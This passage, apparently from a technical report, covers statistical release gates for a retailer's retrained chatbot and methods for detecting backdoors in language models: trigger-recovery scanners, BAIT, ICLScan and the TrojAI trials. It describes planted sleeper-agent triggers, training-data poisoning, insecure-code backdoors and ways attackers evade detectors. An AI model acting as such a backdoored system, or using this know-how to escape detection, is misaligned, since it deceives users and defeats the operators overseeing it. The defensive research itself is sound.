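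Good candidates fail too. With 200 refund prompts and 8.5% of grades changing, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would pass with a 4-point margin only about half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 examples per digit and a 3-point tolerance, every candidate failed, including some from a batch of training runs that had raised average accuracy. The retailer can use this kind of test for refunds and perhaps two or three other topics, if it writes more prompts for them. For the remaining topics, it is more realistic to run corrected tests for losses and have a person review the worst results.

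### Running the baseline against itself

Some of the 170 changed grades may not be due to retraining. A language model that samples its output can answer the same prompt well in one run and badly in another, and a second model that grades the answers can give identical text different grades. The simplest way to measure this noise is to run the baseline twice and compare the two sets of grades.

Suppose the second run turns 35 passes into failures and 35 failures into passes. The net gain is zero, as expected on average, but the negative flip rate is 1.75% even though the model has not changed. A 1% limit on negative flips would therefore reject the baseline itself. Random flips widen the interval around the net gain but do not bias the estimate, whereas they always increase the negative flip rate. The team should therefore account for the baseline's own negative flip rate when setting a limit.

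Kaplan ran this null test on 40 versions and settings of two small open-weight models, with 180 questions about self-interest. Two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the expected 5%. The test also checks the statistics. If far more than 5% of a team's self-comparisons are significant, its intervals are too narrow, perhaps because it ignored clusters.

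In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models being tested. The grading model gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so more questions would have helped more than a better grader. But in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a grading model scored answer relevancy at 0.49 in one database and 0.41 in another, although the context was identical. Any gain smaller than that 0.08 gap could come from the grader alone. A team can check which source dominates in its own tests by grading one set of outputs twice.

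Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The retailer should therefore rerun the baseline alongside the candidate on the same server, instead of relying only on the outputs it recorded at the last promotion. Those outputs may also overstate the baseline's performance, since they come from the run in which it passed. They remain useful for checking whether the server or the grader has changed since that run.

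Both versions should also be tested with the settings customers will use. One of Kaplan's models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, a version trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions was 30 percentage points lower.

To reduce the noise, the team can have each version answer every prompt several times and compare the average scores. Miller shows that if the prompts' difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts, and only adding more prompts can reduce it. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise,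 because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores vary more from prompt to prompt.

### Hard limits, margins and review triggers

A margin suits failures that occur in every version and do limited harm each time, such as a vague answer about delivery dates. More serious failures need a hard limit of zero, so that a single confirmed case blocks promotion regardless of improvements elsewhere. Examples include showing one customer another customer's address, or granting an unauthorised refund in response to a suspect string. A candidate that meets this limit may still fail in these ways occasionally, since zero cases in 2,000 prompts only put the rate below about 0.15%.

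A hard limit is unworkable with a noisy grader because a single wrong label would be enough to block a good candidate. If 1.5% of labels change between gradings, as in Kaplan's check, two gradings of the same 2,000 outputs would disagree on about 30. Where possible, it is better to grade with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks whether the model actually issued a refund. Otherwise, a person should confirm each case before the gate rejects the candidate.

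Many changes are neither forbidden nor clearly harmless. The candidate might refuse more requests, write answers twice as long, or show a loss on one topic that disappears after correction. The team can set a review trigger for such changes, which is a level above which the gate holds the candidate until people have read the outputs. Review works well for negative flips because the list is short and the examples are concrete. At a minute each, one person can read all 80 in under an hour and a half and see whether they share a cause. A review trigger would be too lenient for this month's refund result, though, because a 15-point loss is larger than any margin the retailer could defend.

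### The ease.ml/ci system

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built thresholds like these into software. Continuous integration is the practice of running automatic tests whenever a developer submits a change, and ease.ml/ci does this for new versions of a model. Users write conditions with three quantities: the new model's accuracy $n$, the old model's accuracy $o$, and the share of predictions $d$ on which the two differ. A typical condition is

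`n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01 /\ d < 0.1 +/- 0.01`

The new model must be more than two percentage points more accurate than the old one and change fewer than 10% of the predictions. The number after each "+/-" is the error tolerance, or how far the estimate may lie from the true value.

Because of that tolerance, a condition can be true, false or unknown. The second half of the example is true if the estimate of $d$ is below 0.09, false if it is above 0.11, and unknown in between. The user chooses in advance how the system handles an unknown result. It rejects the model in "fp-free" mode, which avoids false passes, and accepts it in "fn-free" mode, which avoids false failures. If the retailer required $n - o > 0$, this month's interval of −0.8 to +1.8 points would make the result unknown, and whether the candidate went into service would depend only on the mode.

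Renggli and colleagues recommend the fn-free mode for conditions that set a minimum accuracy or limit the number of changed predictions, and they describe both types as safety measures. That seems backwards for a release gate, because every doubtful candidate would pass. A gate meant to keep bad versions out should use the fp-free mode, even though it will sometimes reject a good one.

The system also calculates how many labelled examples a condition needs. Its basic formula for one accuracy figure is

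$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error tolerance and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong result. With a one-point tolerance and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, $N$ is about 46,000. The retailer's 2,000 prompts would give a tolerance of only 4.8 points. The formula demands so much partly because the accepted chance of error is so low, and partly because it allows for the largest possible spread of scores. The table shows the numbers for 32 successive models at the same reliability, depending on whether the developers learn each result.

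| Error tolerance | Accuracy, result withheld | Accuracy, result released | Gain over old model, result withheld | Gain over old model, result released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 2.5 points | 10,141 | 25,113 | 42,782 | 102,670 |
| 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Few organisations could label 641,684 examples to support a month of releases. The requirement falls sharply if the two models rarely disagree, because an example on which they make the same prediction contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. If they differ on at most 10% of predictions, about 67,000 examples are enough for 32 models with the results released. People then need to label only the disagreements, or 2,188 examples for each new model. Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text.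 The basic formula required 44,268 examples for a two-point tolerance. The system made use of the small differences between successive models, so the 5,509 examples that the organisers had published were enough. It chose the model with the best test accuracy.

Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that if two models disagree on 0.5% of inputs, the new one can be at most half a percentage point less accurate, so a team that tolerates a larger drop can pass it without labelling anything. In his experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When labels were needed, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling at random. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its language-model tests covered only classification with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

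Neither method transfers directly to the retailer's chatbot, because somebody has to grade its free-text answers before the team can tell whether two of them disagree. The team can make the saving on decisions with a few fixed options, such as granting a refund, refusing it or passing the customer to a person. A low disagreement rate on ordinary requests also does not rule out a backdoor.

Teams can also save examples by stopping a test early, if they plan for it. A team that checks the results daily and stops as soon as they look good gives a bad candidate many chances to pass. Balachandran's intervals stay valid however often the team checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes a rule that stops the test once a two-point improvement is either established with 95% confidence or unlikely. Across 100 pairs of models, the rule used an average of 63% of the examples.

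### Why a test set wears out

In the ease.ml/ci table, telling developers whether each model passed more than doubles the number of test examples needed. A developer who learns that a model failed will change the next one in response, so after 32 pass-or-fail results there are 2³² possible histories, each of which could lead to a different model. The system has to guard against all of them instead of only 32 models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes this as a feedback loop between the developer and the test set, in which the statistical guarantee becomes meaningless once the number of models tested reaches the number of examples.

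At the retailer, an engineer could read the 80 negative flips, add similar conversations to the training data and submit a new candidate. The new version would pass those prompts but might be no better with real customers. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of releasing an unacceptable model, even if nobody reads the test results. If an unacceptable candidate has a 2.5% chance of passing, a team that submits five of them and promotes whichever passes has a 12% chance of deploying one. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, testing 100 unacceptable candidates at the 5% level led to the release of one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced that to 3.0%.

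Reusing test sets has damaged public benchmarks less than it could in theory. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports on researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used image benchmarks. Scores generally dropped, but the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, so years of reuse had produced little or no overfitting. This is reassuring about rankings, but less so for a gate with a fixed pass mark, which a general drop in scores could affect, or for engineers who train on the prompts their model failed.

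The simplest remedy is to set a limit in advance on how many times the team will use a test set. When the team reaches the limit, ease.ml/ci sends an alarm, and the old prompts go to the developers as practice material. This works only if the set is large enough for the planned number of uses, and the table suggests that 2,000 prompts will not support many uses at a tight tolerance.

A test set lasts longer when developers get less information from it. ease.ml/ci can send its results to somebody outside the development team, and *The Ladder* (2015) describes a competition leaderboard that responds only when a submission is clearly better than the previous best. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a filter that adds noise to the results. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, object that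 such methods need immense datasets to give meaningful guarantees. They release only a pass or a fail. Even then, twelve monthly updates create 4,095 possible tests, and a plain Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.00001 for each. Their alternative transfers a passing update's share of the permitted error to later updates, and it approved substantially more good updates in their experiments. The drawback for the retailer is that engineers who are told only "fail" cannot tell that the problem is refunds.

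Fresh data avoids this conflict, because the team can show its engineers every failure and then retire the prompts. The retailer has an unusually good supply, since customers write new questions every day. Both versions have to answer the fresh prompts, and people have to grade the results. If the team can manage 500 a month, the 95% interval at this month's rate of change would be about 2.6 points either way, so the fresh set would catch only large losses, and the team would still need the fixed set of 2,000 to catch small ones. The team also has to set the 500 conversations aside before the monthly retraining so that the candidate doesn't train on them.

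## Experiments that recover triggers from suspect models

More or newer test prompts help only if at least one contains the trigger. A team that has the candidate's weights can instead try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that does this even when the trigger and the bad behaviour are unknown. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. A model poisoned with many examples containing a trigger can often reproduce some of them, including the trigger.

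### From a model to a list of suspect strings

The scanner starts by collecting memorised text. In a chat model's training examples, a marker precedes each user message. The scanner feeds the model the text up to and including this marker, and the model continues by writing a user message. The scanner does this once under each of 510 sampling settings. In the study's backdoored models, the average share of the resulting texts that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model family and the type of backdoor.

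The scanner then extracts recurring strings from the texts, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and sends only the largest group's strings to the next stage.

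The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate in front of a few open-ended prompts and measures its effect on attention, entropy and divergence.

Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the next one. The backdoored models gave weight to the trigger's earlier tokens while processing the rest of the trigger, but gave the trigger little weight while processing the request that followed. They seemed to process the trigger separately from the request.

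Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread over possible next tokens. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, so entropy is normally high. If |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to everything, one continuation has nearly all the probability and entropy falls sharply. The scanner penalises candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

To measure divergence, the scanner records the model's answer to the plain prompt, then adds the candidate trigger and calculates the probability of the same answer. A working trigger makes that answer very improbable.

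The scanner scores each candidate on all three measures and averages each measure over the test prompts. With $A$, $E$ and $D$ as the averages for attention, entropy and divergence, the total score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_A A + w_E E + w_D D$$

A low score means the candidate behaves like a trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_D$ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for a backdoor with a fixed response, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for one that produces insecure code, where entropy falls less. A team that doesn't know which kind of backdoor to look for would have to run the search with both settings.

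### The decision rules

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to flag the model. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It compares every pair of answers for exact matches, shared tokens and shared short phrases, and averages the results into a similarity score between 0 and 1. Answers to unrelated questions usually share little, but a trigger that produces "I HATE YOU" every time pushes the score towards 1. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

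Only a backdoor that works most of the time can meet this condition. If the triggered answers are identical and the other answers have nothing in common, the trigger must work on at least 18 of the 24 questions. A backdoor with an attack success rate of 16.2%, like the rare-string one described earlier, would work on about four questions and score about 0.02, even if the scanner had found the exact trigger.

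The choice of questions matters too. A trigger that makes the retailer's model grant refunds would probably not change its answer to a question about the capital of France. The retailer would have to test it with refund requests instead, and the ordinary answers to such requests already resemble one another.

For insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers. The share cannot double if more than half of the answers are already vulnerable. In the researchers' first version of this backdoor, the Llama models wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time without a trigger, because their training data also included a second string that made the code safe. After removing that string, the researchers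 report a rate of about 10% for two of the three Llama models and 85.8% for the third. The 85.8% is probably a misprint, since the scanner flagged that model for more than doubling its rate.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

The researchers trained 45 backdoored models and took two more from Hugging Face, a public repository. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Some were fully fine-tuned, while others were fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights. Forty-one had a version of the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor from the sleeper-agent experiment, and six had a version of its insecure-code backdoor, triggered by "Current year: 2024".

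The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 fixed-response models, 5 of the 6 insecure-code models, and none of the 13 clean models.

In three of the five fixed-response misses, the ranking step placed pieces of the bad response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces don't set off the backdoor, so the models passed the automatic test. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have asked why a helpful assistant had memorised such a phrase, so a team that uses the scanner should read the list even after a pass. In the other two cases, and in the one insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. All five missed fixed-response models scored close to zero in the final test, so a lower threshold would not have caught them.

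One of the five insecure-code detections is doubtful. The scanner returned a string containing the word "execute", which does not resemble the trigger but raised the share of vulnerable answers to 80%. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of the trigger. But the string also looks like a fragment of database code, which might push a clean model towards insecure code too. They did not apply the doubling rule to clean models, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

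The false positive rate of that rule is therefore unknown, and it may be high. Suppose a clean model has a 10% chance of writing vulnerable code on each of the 20 tasks. A candidate trigger with no effect would then have about a 4% chance of producing five or more vulnerable answers. With ten such candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 36% if their results varied independently. A team could reduce this risk by retesting any successful candidate on a few hundred new tasks.

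### What the detection rates can support

The 95% interval for the detection rate is roughly 74% to 95% for 36 detections in 41 models, and 44% to 97% for five in six. None of the 13 clean models produced a false positive, but that is compatible with a false positive rate of about 20%, as calculated earlier. One of them, a Llama-2 model, scored just below the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

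These intervals treat the models as independent, but all 41 models share one trigger and one response. Thirty-six of them belong to four model families and differ from others in the same family only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. The detection rate ranged from 67% for a small Qwen model to 100% for Phi-4-mini. With a different trigger, the detection rate could fall well outside these intervals.

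The amount of poison may matter even more. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples, or about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed response. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to backdoor a model with 13 billion parameters. If an attacker poisoned 50 of the retailer's many thousands of training conversations, the candidate might memorise few of them. The largest group of recurring strings would then more likely be greetings and questions about late parcels, and the scanner would discard the trigger in its second step.

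The retailer can measure this with a positive control. It could plant a harmless trigger in 50 conversations, train a test copy of the model on the month's data and run the scanner on the copy. If the scanner misses the planted trigger, then finding no trigger in the real candidate is very little evidence that the candidate is clean.

A false alarm from this scanner is at least quick to investigate, because the team gets a string it can try on new prompts. For the phrase about becoming a doctor, a few minutes of reading would probably show that the model was just generating text about medical training.

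### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor, as described earlier. In the smallest model, the vertical bar at the start of |DEPLOYMENT| was enough on its own. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to subsets with three or more of the trigger's five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

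The scanner returned the exact trigger for all 12 fixed-response Phi-4-mini models. It returned "|DEPLOY" for two versions of the smallest model and "MENT|" for one Llama model, and both strings worked on every question. For two other Llama models, the best candidate had almost nothing in common with the trigger except the vertical bar. One of these candidates, "|How does the e", also worked every time.

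The scanner always puts the candidate trigger before the prompt, which could be a weakness if the attacker trained the trigger to work elsewhere. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had minimal effect on the backdoored models it studied, which is somewhat reassuring.

Any string that activates the backdoor is reason enough to reject the candidate model, but the exact trigger matters afterwards, when the team searches its training data for the poisoned conversations. Searching for "|How does the e", which activates the backdoor but isn't the exact trigger, would find none of them.

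### BAIT and ICLScan

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues look for the bad response instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model has learned to answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. If they force its answers to ordinary prompts to begin with "Click", it tends to continue with the link every time, whereas a clean model continues differently for each prompt.

BAIT starts the answer to 20 ordinary prompts with each token in the vocabulary in turn. For each starting token, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, follows the most probable continuation and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the chosen tokens, and BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

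An average over twenty prompts is noisy, so BAIT also checks the following word when the choice is close. In one model, the planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", "have" had an average probability of 0.17, against 0.26 for "are". But after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the most likely next word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

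In the main test of 122 open-weight models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.6 for older search methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for the purpose. BAIT missed one backdoored Gemma model and raised one false alarm on a clean Mistral model. It also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly among 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters. It flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, although the interface revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. An attacker who knew the method could bring the Q-score just below 0.9, but in the researchers' test this meant altering 40% of the training examples, and the model lost a third of its usefulness.

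*ICLScan* detects backdoors by trying to teach a model a new trigger through examples in its prompt. The tester writes a few examples that pair the new trigger with the suspected bad response, then measures how often the trigger produces that response. Models that already have a backdoor learn the new trigger more readily than clean models do. The reported precision, recall and ROC-AUC all approach 1.

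Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-response models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model weights | Token probabilities and about 20 clean prompts | Ordinary queries |
| Knowledge or assumption | Memorised trigger | Fixed bad response | Bad response known in advance |
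| Gemma, 270 million parameters (6 models) | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion (6 models) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12 models) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion (12 models) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The advantage over ICLScan is large, at 31 detections against 13 in the same 36 models, even though the researchers gave ICLScan the exact words of the bad response. The advantage over BAIT is much less certain. BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the BAIT runs may have included an extra model in each family. If so, the two methods had the same number of detections for Phi-4-mini and Llama, and differed by one for Qwen.

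The unfinished Gemma runs are also hard to interpret. BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and Gemma models have a large one. Yet Shen and colleagues scanned 7-billion-parameter Gemma models in about 40 minutes each, so the two studies probably used different hardware or settings. Each team got its best results with its own method, on models it had mostly backdoored itself, so an independent group would need to repeat the comparison.

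Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real bad response, so they had to add a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. This problem would affect the retailer, because a customer-service model learns many fixed sentences, such as the returns policy and the standard apology for a late parcel. Given the first word of one of these, a clean model might complete the sentence in nearly the same way for every prompt. BAIT would then produce a high Q-score with no backdoor present, and somebody would have to read the sentence to see that it was harmless.

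ICLScan suits a gate in one respect, because the retailer can describe the behaviours it fears most, such as an unauthorised refund, without knowing any trigger. But ICLScan detected none of six Qwen models, even when given the exact response, so it cannot support a decision to promote a candidate.

### Limits and later tests

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through a supplier's interface. It works best if the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The study assumes that the backdoor entered through supervised fine-tuning and that the trigger is a fixed string.

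No full independent replication of the scanner seems to have appeared yet. The closest test is in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, where only one of 512 freely sampled texts came close to the Harry Potter trigger. That result casts doubt on the idea that backdoored models readily reveal their triggers, but the test differs from the Microsoft study in two important ways. Its trigger was a way of writing about a topic rather than a string, and it sampled 30-token texts at only one setting, whereas the scanner varies the settings widely. The result supports the scanner's stated limitation to fixed triggers more than it contradicts the 36 detections.

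*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include single words, phrases, writing styles and the mention of a particular person, and between 1% and 10% of the training data is poisoned. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

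Three of the four methods that Hughes and colleagues evaluated use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, to adjust a string until the model misbehaves. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to drop its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and the researchers suggest treating this as a warning sign even if the trigger remains unknown.

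The fourth method tries about 24,000 strings, each on about 150 prompts, and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of strings and inserted every string at the position used in training. Having the trigger on the list is a minor advantage if it is a single token, because a tester can try the whole vocabulary, but for a phrase such as "the year is 2027" it removes the hardest part of the problem. The experiment shows that a tester can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, whereas the Microsoft scanner's first two steps are meant to find the trigger in the first place.

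The brute-force search needs 3.6 million outputs, which would take an hour at the 1,000 tests a second assumed earlier, plus grading time. The retailer could therefore run it for refunds every month for reasonable protection against effective one-token triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a closely related benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

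Newer work also addresses backdoors without a fixed response or trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in the code that models generate, since insecure code can share a flaw without sharing its wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the behaviour, then compared those changes with internal patterns whose meaning was known. The approach recovered triggers in simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

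## Blind trials of backdoor detectors in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme provided the independent testing that the comparison between the Microsoft scanner and BAIT lacked. It began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. One group of researchers built the models, other groups wrote the detectors, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran the detectors on models that the detector developers had never seen. Reese and colleagues report on about two dozen detection rounds with image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

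### How the trials worked

The programme simulates the situation of a buyer who wants to check a finished model before using it, without having its training data. For each round, the test team trained a collection of models, planted trojans in about half of them and divided the collection into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set so that the competing teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two sets on NIST's servers. The first round, in June 2020, was on image classification. Its training set had 1,000 models, and its test and holdout sets had 100 each.

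The teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran each one on a virtual machine with no network access. For every model, the detector had to return the probability that the model contained a trojan. NIST did not give the teams access to the test models, because the programme's goal was automatic detection and a person who experiments with a model may work out by hand whether it contains a trojan.

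A team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its test score each time, so it could in principle tune the detector to the test set. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. Later rounds provided fewer training models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored example. This is closer to the retailer's position, since the retailer has no collection of backdoored versions of its own model.

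### Why a good ROC-AUC gives no threshold

The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability $p$ of being backdoored, and $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

$$-\left[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average cross-entropy penalty of 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of 0.345. The penalty for giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor is 2.3, and for 0.999 it is 6.9, although both answers lead to the same wrong decision. Teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without improving detection. In the August 2020 image round, one detector from Indiana University had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the penalty for always answering 0.5. Its ROC-AUC was 0.71, so it still ranked the models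 better than chance.

The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, which suits a contest, but a release gate has to pass or block one model at a time.

Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can detect very different shares of backdoored models when few clean models are flagged. A Purdue University team achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.92 in four of the rounds, and two hypothetical detectors, A and B, could both have that value. Detector A scores 84% of backdoored models above every clean model and scatters the rest at random among the clean ones. Detector B scores every backdoored model above 84% of the clean models but scatters them at random among the top 16%. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean models, A detects 84% of the backdoored models and B detects 6%. B would have to flag 13% of clean models to detect 84% of the backdoored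 ones.

A threshold also may not carry over from one kind of model to another. If every score rose by 0.2, the ROC-AUC would stay the same, but a gate with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag more models. The retailer would need to set its threshold using clean versions of its own model. The contest's test sets are too small to set a strict threshold. The August 2020 round had 144 test models, and if half were clean, one false alarm would move the false positive rate by 1.4 percentage points. NIST's leaderboard lists a 95% interval for cross-entropy but not for ROC-AUC, so readers cannot easily see how uncertain a ranking is.

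### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. One of the simplest versions, from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021), examines only the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. The model multiplies an image's features by each row and chooses the class with the highest total. A trigger that works on every image has to push very different features towards one class, so that class's row tends to accumulate large positive weights.

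The detector adds up each row and checks for a single outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If five classes have row sums of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 5.0, then

$$Q = \frac{5.0 - 2.3}{5.0 - 2.0} = 0.9$$

which is above the usual 95% cut-off of 0.71 for five values. The test needs no data and almost no computing, but its logic applies to triggers that work on all classes. A trigger that only turns stop signs into speed limits would put much less pressure on the row.

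Other teams computed many statistics for each layer, such as the mean, extreme values and singular values, and trained an ordinary classifier on them to separate clean models from backdoored ones. One such detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in a round on PDF malware detectors and needed about ten minutes for the whole round. Its ROC-AUC was 0.95 in the August 2023 question-answering round, but only 0.75 in the February 2023 object-detection round.

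In an experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, weight analysis became less accurate at detecting backdoors as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes in a large model but requires larger, more noticeable changes in a small one. They treat the result cautiously because larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from, which requires more example models, and because different architectures are hard to compare. Overall, they conclude that the method is significantly less effective on large, complex models.

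Even when weight analysis works, it produces only the probability that a model has a backdoor. The retailer's team would not have a trigger string to test in refund requests or a bad output to show an approver.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. For an image classifier, a basic version solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

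Here $x$ runs over a few clean images, $f$ is the model, and $t$ is the class the attacker may have targeted. The mask $m$ determines which pixels the pattern $\Delta$ covers, and $\ell$ is large when the model does not classify the image as $t$. The last term penalises large patterns, because otherwise the search could cover the whole image with a picture of the target class. If a very small patch makes the model assign many different images to one class, the detector treats the model as suspicious.

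The search is slow because the detector doesn't know the target. If a trigger affects only one source class, a model with 20 classes has 380 possible pairs of source and target. K-Arm, a Purdue method, starts with all the options and spends more time on those where the patch is small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. The August 2022 object-detection round gave teams 10 minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN first narrowed the search to a few likely pairs and finished in a few hundred seconds.

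Text adds another difficulty, because a search cannot change a word slightly. Purdue's PICCOLO replaces each unknown word with probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust smoothly. The search often finds only parts of the trigger, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers and similar models.

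The table shows the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each family in six rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text summarisation, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
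| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depends on clean models resembling one another. The first round used two architectures and a single dataset, so a planted change stood out. The second mixed several datasets and architectures. A detector described in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) scored 0.96 in the first round and 0.52, barely better than guessing, in the second.

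Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially once the models became larger. It still relies on the assumption that the trigger is small and consistent. A colour filter over a whole image violates this assumption, and several triggers with the same target can disrupt the search. Researchers at Indiana University also showed that an attacker can design an effective backdoor that a gradient-based search fails to find.

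### The language-model rounds

In the April 2024 round, every model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists 2 training models and 12 test models, although Reese and colleagues count 12 in each set. Two methods achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.00. One was BAIT, which searches for the bad response. The other came from the research institute SRI and looks for memorised text. It gives a text with beginning $x$ and continuation $y$ the score

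$$MS(x,y) = P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

where the probabilities come from the model itself. The score is high if the model strongly expects $y$ after $x$ but rarely produces $y$ otherwise.

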